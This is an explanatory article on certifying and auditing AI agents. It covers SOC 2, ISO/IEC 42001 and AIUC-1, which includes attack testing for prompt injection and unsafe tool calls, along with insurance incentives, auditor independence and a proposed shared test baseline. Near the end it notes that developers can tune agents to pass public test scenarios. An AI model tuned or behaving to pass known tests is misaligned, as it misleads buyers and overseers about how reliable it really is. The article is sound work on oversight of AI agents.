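Buyers of business software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls on security and sometimes on other matters, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it suits the yearly check of the shop's records. But the provider chooses its own controls, so it could promise to review its agents' permissions every quarter, do so, and get a clean report even though the agents have unrestricted network access.

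ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. Certificates normally run for three years, with a smaller audit each year. They apply to the organisation's management system, not to any particular agent.

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to testing the agent itself. AIUC is a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified support agent, describes the process. A company seeking certification supplies evidence and fixes any gaps. Testers then check its agent for invented answers, unsafe tool calls and vulnerability to attack, and the company receives a report and a certificate. Accredited firms such as Schellman collect the evidence and write the report, while AIUC runs the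 technical tests and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, which lists certified companies in its public registry, says the agents also undergo attack tests every quarter.

Only a few companies are known to have the certificate, and few details of their tests are public. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous reference page, lists Intercom, which makes Fin, and UiPath, whose business-automation agents went through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and UiPath's agents had passed them all, the upper bound on their failure rate in comparable actions would be 0.15%. The number of scenarios means little without the number of failures. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says only that testers modelled the voice-agent company's scenarios on real failures, including prompt injection. *Lovable gets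 AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs, the professional body behind SOC 2, launched a joint certification in October. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A buyer could then learn from one source how a company runs its controls and how its agent performed in tests.

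The insurance is meant to give companies a reason to meet the standard. When AIUC launched, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". Insurers see where agents fail and can insist on precautions before they offer cover. ElevenLabs says its certificate allowed leading insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time. But this market is still small. Most of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report described in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). Many insurers may therefore be covering agents without having asked what those agents can access.

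### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, points out that AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors. Two of the certified companies, UiPath and ElevenLabs, contributed technical advice to the standard. Critics compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many ratings proved far too high.

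AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This incentive is real, but it applies only to clients who buy the insurance, which Mindgard describes as a separate purchase, and only to the share of the risk that AIUC keeps. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back Lovable's cover, so they may have more reason than AIUC to look closely at the tests. AIUC also receives certification fees immediately, while claims may take years to arrive.

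Independence is also difficult without insurance. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic even so. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's October review is some evidence that it can criticise Anthropic, although Anthropic had the right to veto the review and chose not to use it. A legal right of access, like the one bank supervisors have, would address Anthropic's power to withdraw access but not the social ties.

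Even an honest audit can give false assurance. Companies with an AIUC-1 certificate can put a badge on their websites and in sales material, but the badge doesn't show which version passed or what the testers tried. A vendor's certificate also can't cover what customers do later. If a Lovable customer gives the agent the password to its production database, nobody has audited the resulting system. Buyers should ask for the full report, including the failures, and then test their own deployment.

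### Whether a baseline would make audits comparable

At present, a buyer comparing two certified agents may find that one was tested on 2,000 office automation scenarios and the other on an unknown number of telephone calls. A shared baseline would largely solve this problem for settings and limits. Two auditors would check the same values and try the same forbidden requests, so a buyer could compare their reports. Clients would also find it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. If an auditor accepted unrestricted egress, anyone could repeat the test and see the agent fail.

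Behaviour is harder to compare, since a wrongful refund and a botched hospital appointment are different failures. A baseline could still standardise testing by setting a minimum number of independent scenarios, requiring some attacks from outside testers, and defining what counts as a failure. Reports would then list the versions tested, every failure and every exception.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. But if the test scenarios are public, developers can tune their agents to pass them. The community could keep each year's scenarios secret until it replaces them, then publish the old ones. Other testers could then repeat old audits and check whether the auditors had counted the failures correctly.
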